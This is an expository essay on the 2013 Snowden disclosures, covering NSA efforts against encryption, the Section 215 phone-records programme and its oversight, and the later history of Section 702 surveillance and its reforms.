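# The Snowden disclosures and the loss of trust in intelligence agencies as guardians of cybersecurity

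## The 2013 disclosures and the NSA's two missions

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and breaks the codes that protect them. It also protects the US government's own communications from foreign codebreakers. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor at the agency, had copied and given to journalists. The documents showed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of people not suspected of any wrongdoing, that it used data from the largest internet companies, and that it had worked for years to weaken the encryption that banks, hospitals and ordinary users depend on. The work against encryption affected the agency's protective mission most directly, because engineers inside and outside government relied on standards that the NSA had helped write.

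### How the documents reached the press

Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras (2013), in *Edward Snowden*, described Snowden, then 29, as a former CIA technical assistant who had spent four years working at the NSA for outside contractors, including Dell and Booz Allen Hamilton. In May 2013 he copied the last set of documents at an NSA office in Hawaii, told his supervisor that he needed a couple of weeks off for medical treatment, and flew to Hong Kong. He let the three journalists decide what to publish, telling them that he had checked every document he handed over and had left out others because they could hurt people.

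Snowden had begun looking for journalists months before. He tried and failed to reach Glenn Greenwald, a Guardian columnist, in late 2012, according to *Part 2* of a chapter from Harris's history of the Pulitzer Prize for Public Service. In January 2013 he instead sent anonymous, encrypted messages to the documentary filmmaker Laura Poitras. Poitras brought in Greenwald and Barton Gellman, who took the material to the Washington Post, so two rival newsrooms were soon working from the same files. Both newspapers let the government argue before publication that particular details were too sensitive to print.

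On 5 June 2013 the Guardian printed a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. *Monumental phone-records monitoring is laid bare* (Cassata and Benac, 2013) called it the first hard evidence of a massive collection programme. The next day the Washington Post and the Guardian both reported on a programme called PRISM, the Post a few minutes earlier. Snowden let the Guardian name him on 9 June, and by the end of the month he was in Moscow. On 30 August the Post published parts of the secret $52.6 billion intelligence budget. The encryption stories came out on 5 September, and reports on email address books, cable taps and mobile phone locations followed between October and December. Both papers won a Pulitzer Prize in 2014, and the Pulitzer Prizes republished their stories as *The Guardian US, by The Guardian US* (2014)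 and *The Washington Post, by The Washington Post* (2014).

The disclosures were of three kinds:

- The NSA practised bulk collection, which means gathering the records of a whole population of users and not only those of identified targets; the Verizon order covered metadata, such as the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what the callers said.
- It obtained the content of emails, chats and files from internet companies, both by legal compulsion through PRISM and, with its British counterpart GCHQ, by copying traffic from the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, an operation called MUSCULAR.
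- Under the code name Bullrun it worked to defeat encryption, in part by weakening commercial products and public standards.

### Bullrun and the SIGINT Enabling Project

The Guardian, the New York Times and ProPublica jointly reported the encryption programme. *Revealed*, ProPublica's version by Ball, Borger and colleagues, begins in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that would have given the NSA a key. Opponents ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union and Silicon Valley executives to the televangelist Pat Robertson, and the White House had backed down by 1996. From 2000, the NSA spent billions of dollars to get similar access covertly.

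The NSA's methods of getting around encryption differed in whom they put at risk. The agency built very fast computers to break codes. It obtained companies' encryption keys, probably in many cases by breaking into servers, and kept them in an internal database. It broke into targets' computers and took messages before the software had encrypted them. These methods can be aimed at particular people or services. But the agency also persuaded manufacturers to build weaknesses into products and used its influence to put weaknesses into standards. Such weaknesses expose everyone who uses the products or follows the standards.

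The SIGINT Enabling Project funded much of this work (SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is the interception of communications). *SIGINT Enabling* (2014), a set of pages from the NSA's budget, puts spending at $298.6 million in 2011, with $275.4 million enacted for 2012 and $254.9 million requested for 2013. By comparison, *Revealed*, a Guardian report by Ball, Borger and Greenwald (2013), puts the yearly cost of PRISM at $20 million. The project's listed aims include to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems", to influence standards for public key technology, and to shape the world market in cryptography so that the NSA could break its products more easily. The officials who drafted the request wrote, "To the consumer and other adversaries, however, the systems' security remains intact." The Guardian's reporters took this to mean that the NSA counted ordinary customers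 among its adversaries. The wording may only be careless, but the plan did depend on customers trusting products that the agency knew were weaker than they looked.

It is less clear how much the project achieved. The budget pages name no company or product, and several of their most striking lines are forecasts for the coming year, written to request funding. Other files in the collection show that the agency still could not break some encryption. Snowden told Guardian readers in June 2013 that properly implemented strong encryption was one of the few things they could rely on. The budget pages are good evidence of what the NSA intended and attempted, but much weaker evidence that it could read everything.

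### Two missions, one body of mathematics

An encryption method is safe only if nobody can break it in a reasonable time, and testing this means trying to break it. Suppose a mathematician at the NSA discovers a shortcut that breaks every key below a certain length. She can use the same discovery to recommend a safe key length to her own government and to identify whose messages the agency can read. If the agency publishes the shortcut, everyone moves to longer keys and the interception stops, but if it keeps the shortcut secret, the interception continues and every American who uses short keys remains exposed. Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, a course for Cambridge students, introduces the dual use of mathematics through cryptography and surveillance, with the Snowden revelations as an early example.

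The argument for keeping both missions in one agency is that good codebreakers know which codes are weak, and what they intercept can warn defenders of an attack. The NSA made the same connection in its SIGINT Enabling budget, where it justified the project partly by its contribution to a national cybersecurity initiative.

The NSA's two missions conflict because Americans and foreigners now use the same products. When the agency was founded in 1952, encryption belonged mainly to diplomats and soldiers, and a weakness in a Soviet cipher machine did not endanger a bank in Ohio. By 2013, ProPublica's Ball and colleagues reported, some of the agency's most intensive efforts targeted the encryption that Americans used for web purchases, company networks and 4G phones. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, warned that whoever builds a back door, a hidden way around a system's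 protection, will not be the only one to exploit it. One NSA office, the Commercial Solutions Center, served both missions. It invited makers of security products to present them to the agency, with the declared goal of improving American cybersecurity. According to a top-secret document, the agency's hacking division used the same programme to cultivate companies that would let it insert weaknesses. A firm that came for a security review could not tell which mission it was dealing with. This conflict is the basis for later proposals to split the NSA.

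### NIST and its reliance on the NSA

Most programmers choose encryption methods by following standards rather than studying the mathematics, because reading all the published designs and attacks would take too long, according to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, writes the American standards. They are meant for federal systems, but industry often adopts them too, and companies that want government contracts have a reason to support them.

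The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and NIST has also relied on the NSA's mathematicians because it lacked enough of its own. Bernstein and colleagues quote the working notes of John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, on a draft standard for random number generators. At a passage on number theory, he wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked whether one of several outside experts, or "one of the NSA guys", could look it over. One person's notes on one draft can't represent all of NIST, but they show how it depended on the NSA in an important case, because the draft covered Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA supplied this generator, and NIST standardized it in 2006 with what the leaked memos appear to confirm was a deliberate weakness.

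NIST responded to the reports of September 2013 by saying that it would not deliberately weaken a standard. Even if that is true, it may not help much, because an institute that cannot check a contribution for itself could pass on a weakness without knowing it. In Scientific American's *NSA Efforts to Evade Encryption Technology Damaged U.S. Cryptography Standard*, the cryptographer Paul Kocher said that the mathematics of encryption was as sound as before, but that people expect a government to write security standards "with pure intent", and the government's credibility had suffered.

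### What the officials said in their defence

The officials' case was stronger than the programmes' secrecy might suggest. In Guardian coverage republished by the Pulitzer Prizes, a senior administration official said that PRISM rested on a statute Congress had recently renewed after hearings and debate, and that the executive branch, Congress and the FISA Court all oversaw it. A judge of the FISA Court, which approves foreign intelligence surveillance in closed proceedings, had signed the Verizon order. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called PRISM "entirely legal" and a source of some of the government's most valuable intelligence. When the encryption stories appeared, his office replied that the NSA's codebreaking mission was no secret, that terrorists and criminals also use codes, and that the newspapers had given adversaries a road map. On this account, Snowden had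 broken a promise of secrecy to reveal programmes that involved all three branches of government, not the work of a rogue agency.

Critics mostly replied that these checks existed but were weak. Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that the court met in secret, heard only the government and published almost none of its opinions. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, had asked how many Americans' communications the NSA was incidentally collecting, and officials told him they could not estimate the number.

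The defence also fitted some programmes better than others. MUSCULAR ran abroad on presidential authority, outside the FISA Court's jurisdiction. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, acknowledged that Congress did little to oversee such work. A senior member of the committee's staff told the Post that the NSA would probably answer questions "if we knew to ask them". Clapper's office defended the encryption programme by appealing to the agency's published mission and cited no court approval.

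### Legitimacy and the missing audience

Clapper claimed that PRISM was legal and that it worked, but neither claim establishes that it was legitimate. Legality depends on what statutes and courts allow, and effectiveness on whether a programme produces useful intelligence. Legitimacy depends on whether the people affected believe that an institution has the right to use its power and uses it properly. Wyden and his fellow senator Mark Udall had pointed out the difference between legality and legitimacy a year before the leaks, when they wrote to the attorney general that most Americans would be "stunned" to learn how secret court opinions had interpreted the Patriot Act. On effectiveness, Snowden told Gellman that his former colleagues were not bad people but wrongly assumed that "if a surveillance program produces information of value, it legitimizes it."

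Political scientists use securitization theory to explain how democracies come to accept exceptional measures, often secret ones. Securitizing an issue means presenting it as a threat to survival so that such measures seem justified. In the original version of the theory, as *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory* summarizes it, the attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts it.

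Surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 only partly fits this pattern. The public heard the argument about terrorism and could read the law, and Congress voted for the new powers in the open. But the measure itself, the daily delivery of everyone's call records, had no audience outside a small circle, because the order forbade Verizon to reveal that it existed. The public therefore could not accept or refuse the measure.

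*The Audience in Securitization Theory* examines which audiences a government has to persuade and why some matter more than others. A defender of the NSA could answer that the audience that counted was the small circle of judges and committee members. This fits the usual picture of secret intelligence, which *Sharing secret information about suspects left in ignorance* (2020) describes as an exclusive product for the politicians who decide policy. It explains how the programmes got their authority, but it does less to explain why the public should feel bound when the people who accepted them on its behalf were not allowed to tell it what they had accepted. Another possible response is to stop using securitization theory to explain the case. A student essay, E-International Relations' *Risk Theory vs. Securitisation*, argues that the surveillance programme looks more like routine risk management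 than a response to an emergency, though it concedes that risk theory has trouble explaining whatever was exceptional about the programme.

*After Snowden* (Bauman, Bigo and colleagues, 2014), which appeared in French as *Repenser l'impact de la surveillance après l'affaire Snowden* (2015), asks where authorities get their legitimacy when they justify their actions by necessity and security. It considers the fear of the NSA as an all-seeing Big Brother largely unfounded. It also argues that agencies which trade data across borders have blurred the line between citizen and foreigner on which national oversight depends. This adds to the number of people left out of oversight. An American could at least vote for a senator who sat on the oversight committee, but a German or Brazilian whose email passed through an American company had no representative there. Officials' assurance that PRISM targeted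 only foreigners did nothing to address their concerns.

If the public can judge a secret programme only after a leak, it learns of the programme and its concealment on the same day and can hardly separate them. It sees only what the leaker took and editors chose to print (the Post reproduced four of the 41 PRISM slides), while officials who might show that the programme saved lives say the proof is classified. This can be unfair to an agency that followed its rules.

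On encryption, the government had put its case to the public in the Clipper Chip debate and lost. "And they went and did it anyway, without telling anyone," said Kocher, who had helped design one of the main protocols for securing web traffic. GCHQ staff had considered the effects of a leak about their own codebreaking in a 2009 paper. According to the Guardian's Ball and colleagues, they worried most about losing the confidence of the companies that shared technical secrets with them, and rated the loss of public trust a moderate risk.

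## Bulk collection of American phone records under Section 215

The court order that the Guardian printed on 5 June 2013 was one of a series that the FISA Court had issued to American phone companies since May 2006 and renewed about every 90 days. From late 2001 until then, the NSA had collected the same records on the president's authority alone. The court based its orders on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation, but its text did not mention the NSA or bulk collection.

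The fullest public account of the programme is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The Board (PCLOB) is an independent, bipartisan, five-member agency that reviews counterterrorism measures. It was barely operating when the story broke, with two permanent staff and a chairman who had taken office a week earlier.

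### From the phone company to the analyst

When someone completes a call, the phone company's equipment creates a record of it, mainly for billing. The record lists the phone numbers, the time and length of the call, and some technical data about its route. The NSA asked the companies to remove data showing which mobile phone tower had handled the call. The records did not include names, but the government could match a number to its owner with a reverse directory or a subpoena.

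About every 90 days, FBI officials signed an application to the FISA Court. The court then issued a general order that set the rules and a separate order to each phone company. For the next 90 days, each company sent the NSA its new call records daily, most of them for calls within the United States. The NSA kept the records for five years.

Analysts could search this database only by starting from a "seed", usually a phone number. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a terrorist organization listed in the court's order. The analyst then followed the seed's calls outward, a method called contact chaining. Numbers in direct contact with the seed are one hop away, their contacts are two hops away, and the court allowed three hops. The Board gave an example of what the extra hops add. Suppose suspect A calls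 B, about whom nothing is known, and the calls look ordinary, so an investigator has no reason to ask for B's records. If those records are already in the database, the analyst can see that B also calls C, whom the agency is watching.

The number of people within reach grows quickly with each hop. If every phone number has *k* contacts and no two numbers share any, then *h* hops lead to *k* to the power *h* numbers. The Board used 75 contacts in its illustration. The table compares that with 40, and the last column multiplies the result by 300, roughly the number of seeds the NSA searched in 2012.

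| Contacts per number | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Three hops from 300 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | 19.2 million |
| 75 | 75 | 5,625 | 421,875 | 126.6 million |

Friends have contacts in common, which lowers the totals. A number with thousands of contacts, such as a bank's helpline, raises them, although NSA technicians could remove some high-volume numbers. Either way, the third hop accounts for nearly all of the phone numbers reached.

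From 2012 the court also let the NSA run all approved seeds automatically and copy everything within three hops into a second database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search this store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, using terms that nobody had linked to terrorism, and the court's orders did not require a record of those searches. The suspicion test therefore protected the original database much better than the copy. The Board estimated that the copy could cover more than 120 million phone numbers, though nobody looked at the vast majority of the records.

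The court's supervision was also weaker than officials later suggested. In January 2009 the Justice Department discovered that an NSA system called the alert list had been comparing incoming phone records with nearly 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had passed the suspicion test. The NSA said it had understood the court's rules to cover only "archived" data. Judge Reggie Walton replied that this "strains credulity". Keith Alexander, the agency's director, told him that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design. For about six months Walton made the NSA ask the court's permission before searching a number. PCLOB found no deliberate abuse and blamed the programme's size and complexity. Rachel Brand, one of its members, pointed out that the government had reported its own violations, years before any leak. But by the time it reported them, the court had been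 renewing the programme for more than two years based on a false description of how it worked.

### How every call became "relevant"

Section 215 required "reasonable grounds to believe" that the records were relevant to an authorized investigation. In a secret 2006 memorandum, government lawyers conceded that a substantial portion of the records would be unrelated to terrorists. They argued that the records were relevant as a whole because terrorists' calls were somewhere among the billions of others, and contact chaining could find them only in a complete archive. Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application on 24 May 2006 in a ten-page order without an opinion. No judge of the court wrote a full explanation of why the phone programme was lawful until August 2013, twelve weeks after the leak.

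PCLOB's majority called this reasoning circular. If records become relevant because the government has a tool that needs all of them, then relevance sets no limit on collection beyond what the government's computers can hold. Terrorists also rent cars, book hotels and borrow library books, so the same argument would justify collecting those records. The government answered that courts often let investigators demand whole sets of documents, most of which prove useless. The Board reviewed the cases and found that the facts of each investigation had always limited the demand. Prosecutors who suspect a doctor of fraud, for example, may take all of that doctor's files, but they may not take every doctor's files on the grounds that some doctors commit fraud.

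The majority also had objections that did not depend on the meaning of "relevant". The statute let the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records. It covered records that a company already had, not those it would create over the next 90 days. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act barred phone companies from giving the government customer records except in listed circumstances, which did not include Section 215 orders. The 2006 memorandum had discussed none of these problems, and no opposing lawyer was there to raise them.

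### Secret law and Clapper's answer

Critics in Congress concentrated on the secrecy of this interpretation even more than on the collection. If a country openly decides to put its phone records in a government database, voters who dislike the decision can try to reverse it. They cannot do so if they can no longer learn from the statute what the government believes it may do. Senator Ron Wyden had warned of the secret interpretation as early as May 2011, when Congress was about to renew Section 215, but he could not reveal what it was. Julian Sanchez, who followed surveillance law closely, concluded that Wyden probably meant the tracking of people's locations, but location was the one kind of call data that the NSA was not using the programme to collect.

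In 2005 the Justice Department reassured Congress that it had used Section 215 only 35 times. A year later a single order could cover all of a phone company's customers, so the public could no longer judge the extent of surveillance from the number of orders.

The government nevertheless argued that Congress had consented by twice extending Section 215 while the programme was running. Courts sometimes presume that a legislature that re-enacts a law accepts the established reading of it. PCLOB's majority rejected the argument, partly because the public could not know what that reading was and so could not hold legislators to account for their votes. Its report recommended that the government publish the legal basis of any continuing programme that affects Americans, while keeping operational details secret. Brand refused to join that recommendation because she did not think the public had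 to know of an intelligence programme, or of its legal justification, for it to be legitimate or lawful. She was surely right about lawfulness, since a secret order from a proper court can be valid, but people can hardly regard a power as legitimate if they do not know it exists.

At a public hearing of the Senate intelligence committee on 12 March 2013, three months before the leak, Wyden asked James Clapper whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, when Wyden pressed him, "Not wittingly." This was false, because the phone programme collected such data. Wyden later said that he had sent Clapper's office the question a day in advance and offered it a chance to amend the answer afterwards.

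In June 2013, after the disclosure, Clapper first told a television interviewer that he had replied in the "least untruthful" manner he could. He then wrote to the committee that his answer was "clearly erroneous" and that he had not thought of Section 215. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because choosing the least untruthful answer would have required him to have the programme in mind. His general counsel, Robert Litt, defended him in January 2014, saying that Clapper had misunderstood the question. Litt said he had told Wyden's staff within days of the hearing that the testimony was inaccurate but could not be corrected publicly because the programme was classified. If Litt was right, Clapper was less to blame than his critics thought, but secrecy rules had still prevented public correction of a false statement for almost three months.

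### The twelve claimed successes

In the summer of 2013, officials argued that the programmes had prevented attacks. They compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism cases to which Section 215 or the surveillance of foreigners' communications had contributed. PCLOB studied the 12 that involved Section 215. Its members received classified briefings, read secret court opinions and inspectors' reports, watched the NSA demonstrate the system, asked the agencies follow-up questions, and held public hearings. The intelligence agencies checked the facts in a draft but had no say over the conclusions.

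For each case, the Board asked what the phone records had contributed and whether investigators could have got the same information by requesting the records of particular suspects. In five cases, the records had shown only that a foreign plot or suspect had no American contacts. In the other seven, they had added or confirmed details about people, most of whom the FBI already knew about. The Board found no instance in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation involving a threat to the United States or had directly helped to discover or disrupt a terrorist plot.

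Officials most often cited the plan to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. The NSA had intercepted emails in which an unknown man asked an Al Qaeda courier about mixing explosives. The FBI identified him as Najibullah Zazi, of Colorado, and followed him to New York. He gave up the plan after the FBI accidentally alerted him to the surveillance. The phone records yielded one concrete result, a previously unknown phone number for Adis Medunjanin, one of Zazi's accomplices. The FBI already knew about Medunjanin and his link to the plot, and did not arrest him until the following January.

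The strongest example in the programme's favour was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego resident. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect connection between his number and one in Somalia that it associated with the militant group Al Shabaab. The FBI then reopened an investigation of Moalin that it had closed for lack of information. In 2013 a jury convicted him and three others of sending money to the group. This was the only time in seven years that the records had arguably identified an unknown suspect. The Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway, because his number was already linked to other investigations.

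That last judgement is speculative because it depends on what investigators would otherwise have done. But the government had picked the 12 cases to show the programme at its best, so the lack of a clear success among them is stronger evidence against the programme's usefulness than it would be in a random sample.

The Board voted three to two to recommend ending the programme, with Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissenting. *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze*, written when the two sat on a later Board, recalled that the 2014 members had split along the same lines over the programme's value. Brand called the government's reading of the law reasonable and noted that more than a dozen FISA Court judges had accepted it. Both dissenters objected to declaring a programme unlawful years after officials had started it in good faith, which they feared would make the agencies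 timid. Cook thought her colleagues gave too much weight to foiled plots. She argued that a tool is also valuable if it confirms other intelligence or helps investigators decide which leads to drop, and she stressed that people had seen fewer than 0.0001 per cent of individuals' information.

The members disagreed less than the vote suggests. Cook agreed that the government had not yet shown that the programme, as designed, justified its potential risks to privacy. All five members wanted the NSA to limit its searches to two hops instead of three and keep records for three years instead of five.

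The Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, a panel of outside advisers appointed by President Obama, had reached a similar view in December 2013. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes the Group's conclusion that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks". The Group wanted phone companies or another private body to hold the records, which the government could search with a court order. In January 2014 Obama announced that he would end the programme in its existing form, and he limited searches to two hops in the meantime.

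### The USA FREEDOM Act and its failure in practice

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued within days of the first story. Because it was a Verizon customer, the leaked order gave it evidence that the NSA was collecting its records. Earlier challengers of secret surveillance had lacked such evidence. A district court dismissed the case in December 2013, but a federal appeals court in New York reversed that decision on 7 May 2015. Writing for a unanimous three-judge panel, Judge Gerard Lynch called the government's theory of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted" (The Intercept, 2015). In a passage published by the ACLU, the court warned that the theory would also allow the government to store everyone's financial records, medical records and email data. According to Justia's summary, *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the judges based their ruling on the statute alone. They did not decide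 whether the programme violated the Constitution, and they did not order it to stop.

Section 215 was due to expire within weeks, and Congress used the deadline to pass the USA FREEDOM Act, which Obama signed on 2 June 2015. The Act prohibited bulk collection under Section 215. Phone companies kept their own records, and the NSA could obtain those within two hops of a particular number if the FISA Court agreed that there was reasonable suspicion. In response to the complaint about secret law, the Act also created a panel of outside lawyers whom the court could invite to argue in important cases, and required the government to publish or summarize the court's significant interpretations of law. The government persuaded the FISA Court to restart the old programme for a 180-day transition, over the ACLU's objections, and bulk collection ended on 29 November 2015.

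The new system was much narrower but still collected a great deal. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reported 151 million call records for 2016, 534 million for 2017 and 434 million for 2018, including duplicates. The 2018 records involved more than 19 million different phone numbers. *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, divides the 2018 phone numbers by the 40 targets covered by orders from the end of 2017 to get at least 484,313 numbers per target. With two hops, this works out at almost 700 contacts per number, far more than the 75 in the Board's old illustration. Automated marketing calls probably explain much of the difference.

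The system's worst problem arose because phone companies had designed their records for billing. In 2018 the NSA found that some companies had sent it inaccurate data. When analysts used a wrong number from the first hop to request the second, they received the records of people who were unconnected to the target and whom the law did not allow the agency to examine. The NSA could not tell the accurate records from the inaccurate ones, so in May 2018 it began deleting all the records it had received under the Act. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the errors came back even after repairs. The programme cost more than $100 million over three years, and the NSA suspended it in early 2019.

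A federal appeals court in California ruled on the convictions of Moalin and the other three men on 2 September 2020, as *Metadata Collection Violated FISA, Ninth Circuit Rules* (Hanna, 2020) reported. According to the court staff's summary in Docket Alarm's *United States v. Moalin*, bulk collection had broken the law, which required the government to show that records were relevant to a particular investigation before collecting them. The court added that the programme might also have violated the Constitution. Justia's *United States v. Moalin* (2020) explains that the men still lost their appeal because the phone records had not tainted the evidence at their trial. The judges had read the classified file to decide this, and they wrote that if officials' public statements had given a different impression of the programme's role, that impression did not match the file. This weakened the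 government's best example of the programme's success.

### The insurance argument

Defenders could accept almost all of this and still want to keep the database. Brand compared its potential benefits with its intrusion on privacy over the long term, and argued that its full value might appear only when the country faced another large plot and analysts had to search years of records from several companies within hours. Other officials told PCLOB that the programme was like a burglar alarm or fire insurance, which people keep even if they have never had a break-in or a fire. This reasoning is sound up to a point, because large attacks are rare and seven years without one are weak evidence of how useful the database would be if another were planned.

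The defenders' main example was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001. In early 2000 he phoned an Al Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know where they came from. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA who had sat on Obama's Review Group, wrote in December 2013 that the phone records programme "would likely have prevented 9/11". PCLOB's majority replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number and could have asked phone companies for any American calls to it. An analyst would have had to single out that number either way, whether to ask the companies or to search a bulk database. Besides, the CIA already knew that Mihdhar had an American visa and did not tell the FBI.

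The Zazi case is a fairer test than the quiet years because it was the kind of emergency Brand described. Investigators had a suspect's name, more than a hundred agents and an attack that appeared imminent, so they had good reason to want to identify his contacts quickly. The bulk records gave them one new phone number, for a man they already knew about. One case is not conclusive, but PCLOB found no other case in which the speed of the searches, the five years of history or the extra hops produced a result that investigators could not have obtained otherwise.

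The policy was also becoming less valuable. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later found that the successor programme produced only 15 intelligence reports and gave the FBI new information just twice. Bamzai and Nitze attributed part of this low yield to changes in technology since the first programme began. The two programmes are not fully comparable, because the successor searched two hops and held no national archive, but a shift in how people communicate would have made the archive less valuable too.

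When the Trump administration confirmed the suspension to Congress in August 2019, it still asked for the legal authority to be renewed, arguing that technology and adversaries' habits might change again. This was a better version of the insurance argument than the one PCLOB had heard, because keeping an unused legal power intrudes on privacy much less than keeping everyone's records in a database. Congress did not agree on a renewal, and the authority expired on 15 March 2020.

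## Section 702 collection, the European court rulings and the lapse of 2026

Congress let the authority for the phone records programme expire in 2020, but after the 2013 disclosures it twice renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law behind PRISM. Section 702 let the NSA obtain the content of messages from American companies without a court order for each target. President George W. Bush had secretly ordered similar surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress authorized it temporarily in 2007 and passed Section 702 in 2008. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, though collection may continue under existing court approval until March 2027.

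### How the collection works

The government may target only a foreigner it reasonably believes is abroad and expects to have intelligence on a certified subject. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) lists four subjects: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, the international drug trade. The target need not be a suspect. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary FISA wiretap, for which a judge must find probable cause that a particular person is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, judges approve the rules for choosing targets, but the government does not tell them who the targets are.

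Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the FISA Court certifications, along with rules for choosing targets, searching the collected messages and handling information about Americans. If the court approves, the two officials may authorize collection for up to a year and send companies written directives to help. A company can contest its directive before the court, which can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply.

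NSA analysts start from a selector, such as a target's email address or phone number. Under PRISM, the government gives the selector to a company such as Google or Microsoft, which must hand over messages to and from that account. In upstream collection, the companies that run the internet's main cables must help the NSA pick out targets' messages from the passing traffic. In 2011 the FISA Court put the yearly total at more than 250 million internet communications, about nine per cent of them from upstream collection.

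Upstream collection caused more legal trouble despite its smaller share. The NSA also took messages that mentioned a target's address, even if neither the sender nor the recipient was a target, and its equipment could not always separate one email from others in the same bundle. In 2011 Judge John Bates of the FISA Court found that the agency was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and that its rules for handling them violated the Constitution. The NSA tightened the rules, and in 2017 it stopped collecting messages "about" targets after admitting that analysts had made improper searches of upstream data. Congress banned such collection in 2024.

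The government may not target Americans under Section 702, but if a student in Ohio writes to a cousin in Karachi who is a target, the NSA obtains their correspondence. Officials call this incidental collection. It happens with any wiretap, but Section 702 has so many targets that it happens on a much larger scale. By the government's count, there were 89,138 targets in 2013 and 268,590 in 2023. PCLOB does not consider the programme bulk collection, because analysts choose each target individually.

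### The reports of "direct access"

The first newspaper stories about PRISM described a broader program. On 6 June 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and the FBI were "tapping directly into the central servers" of nine American internet companies, and the Guardian also wrote of direct access. The companies denied it. Both newspapers had relied on an NSA slide that described PRISM as collection "directly from the servers". The slide contrasted PRISM with upstream collection, which takes data from cables, so its author probably meant only that PRISM data came from the companies. The Post soon added that the author might have been imprecise.

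PCLOB's 2014 account of the programme established that NSA analysts could not browse Google's servers at will. The FBI sent selectors to the companies on the NSA's behalf, and the companies supplied the matching messages. A company could refuse a demand and argue its case in court, as Yahoo did unsuccessfully in 2008.

The correction reassured the public less than the companies might have hoped. Secrecy rules prevented them from describing the demands they received, so users had to take the denials on trust. Google had told the truth about PRISM, but in October 2013 the Post revealed that the NSA was also copying data from Google's private cables without its knowledge, under a program called MUSCULAR.

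### Why PCLOB judged PRISM differently from the phone records

In July 2014, six months after it recommended ending the phone records programme, PCLOB published a much more favourable report on Section 702. Robertson, in *PRISM is legal, says panel that bashed NSA phone spying*, quoted the report's finding that the statute "clearly authorized" PRISM. Congress had openly debated and passed a law describing this kind of surveillance, so the government did not have to argue, as it had for the phone records, that everyone's data was relevant to an investigation.

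The evidence that Section 702 was useful was also much better. PCLOB found about thirty cases in which it had first alerted the government to an unknown terrorist or plot. The phone records had arguably done so once, in Moalin's case. The emails that led the FBI to Zazi were collected under Section 702.

PCLOB still thought that parts of the programme came close to being unconstitutional. It was concerned about the collection of messages "about" targets, the unknown number of Americans' communications in the databases, and searches for particular Americans. But it did not expect political abuse on the scale of the 1970s, when revelations of spying on dissidents led Congress to pass FISA. All its members agreed that Section 702 would be a relatively poor tool for repressing dissent, because it did not allow comprehensive monitoring of any American. This was a reasonable judgement about what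 the NSA could collect, but the worst failures that later came to light were in the FBI's searches of the collected data.

### FBI searches for Americans

The FBI receives messages from only about three per cent of Section 702 targets, those connected to its own national security investigations. Its staff can search these messages for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. Critics call this a "backdoor search", although it is unrelated to back doors in encryption.

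The constitutional dispute is whether searching Section 702 data for an American's messages needs its own justification. The government argues that it has already acquired the messages lawfully, and three federal appeals courts have upheld incidental collection without a warrant. Critics reply that the warrant requirement protects Americans but not the foreigners the government targets, so the government should not avoid the requirement by targeting a foreigner and then search the results for an American. One of the three courts held in 2019 that searching the database could raise a constitutional question separate from collection. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) examines that case, in which a district judge ruled in December 2024 that some of the FBI's searches had required a warrant. The FISA Court has rejected that view.

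The FBI also broke its own rules, which required a specific reason to expect that a search would return foreign intelligence. Its staff searched the data for suspects in the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021 and for people arrested during protests over the killing of George Floyd. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Brookings attributes the misuse more to confusion and incompetence than to malice. That may be true, but the people whose names the FBI searched had no way to know the motive, and a future administration with worse motives could have run the same searches.

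Congress responded in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 for two years. Its supporters counted 56 reforms. FBI staff must now record a reason and get approval before searching for an American, and the Justice Department audits every such search. The Act bans searches meant only to find evidence of an ordinary crime, with narrow exceptions, and requires the FISA Court to hear from an outside lawyer when it reviews the yearly certifications. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

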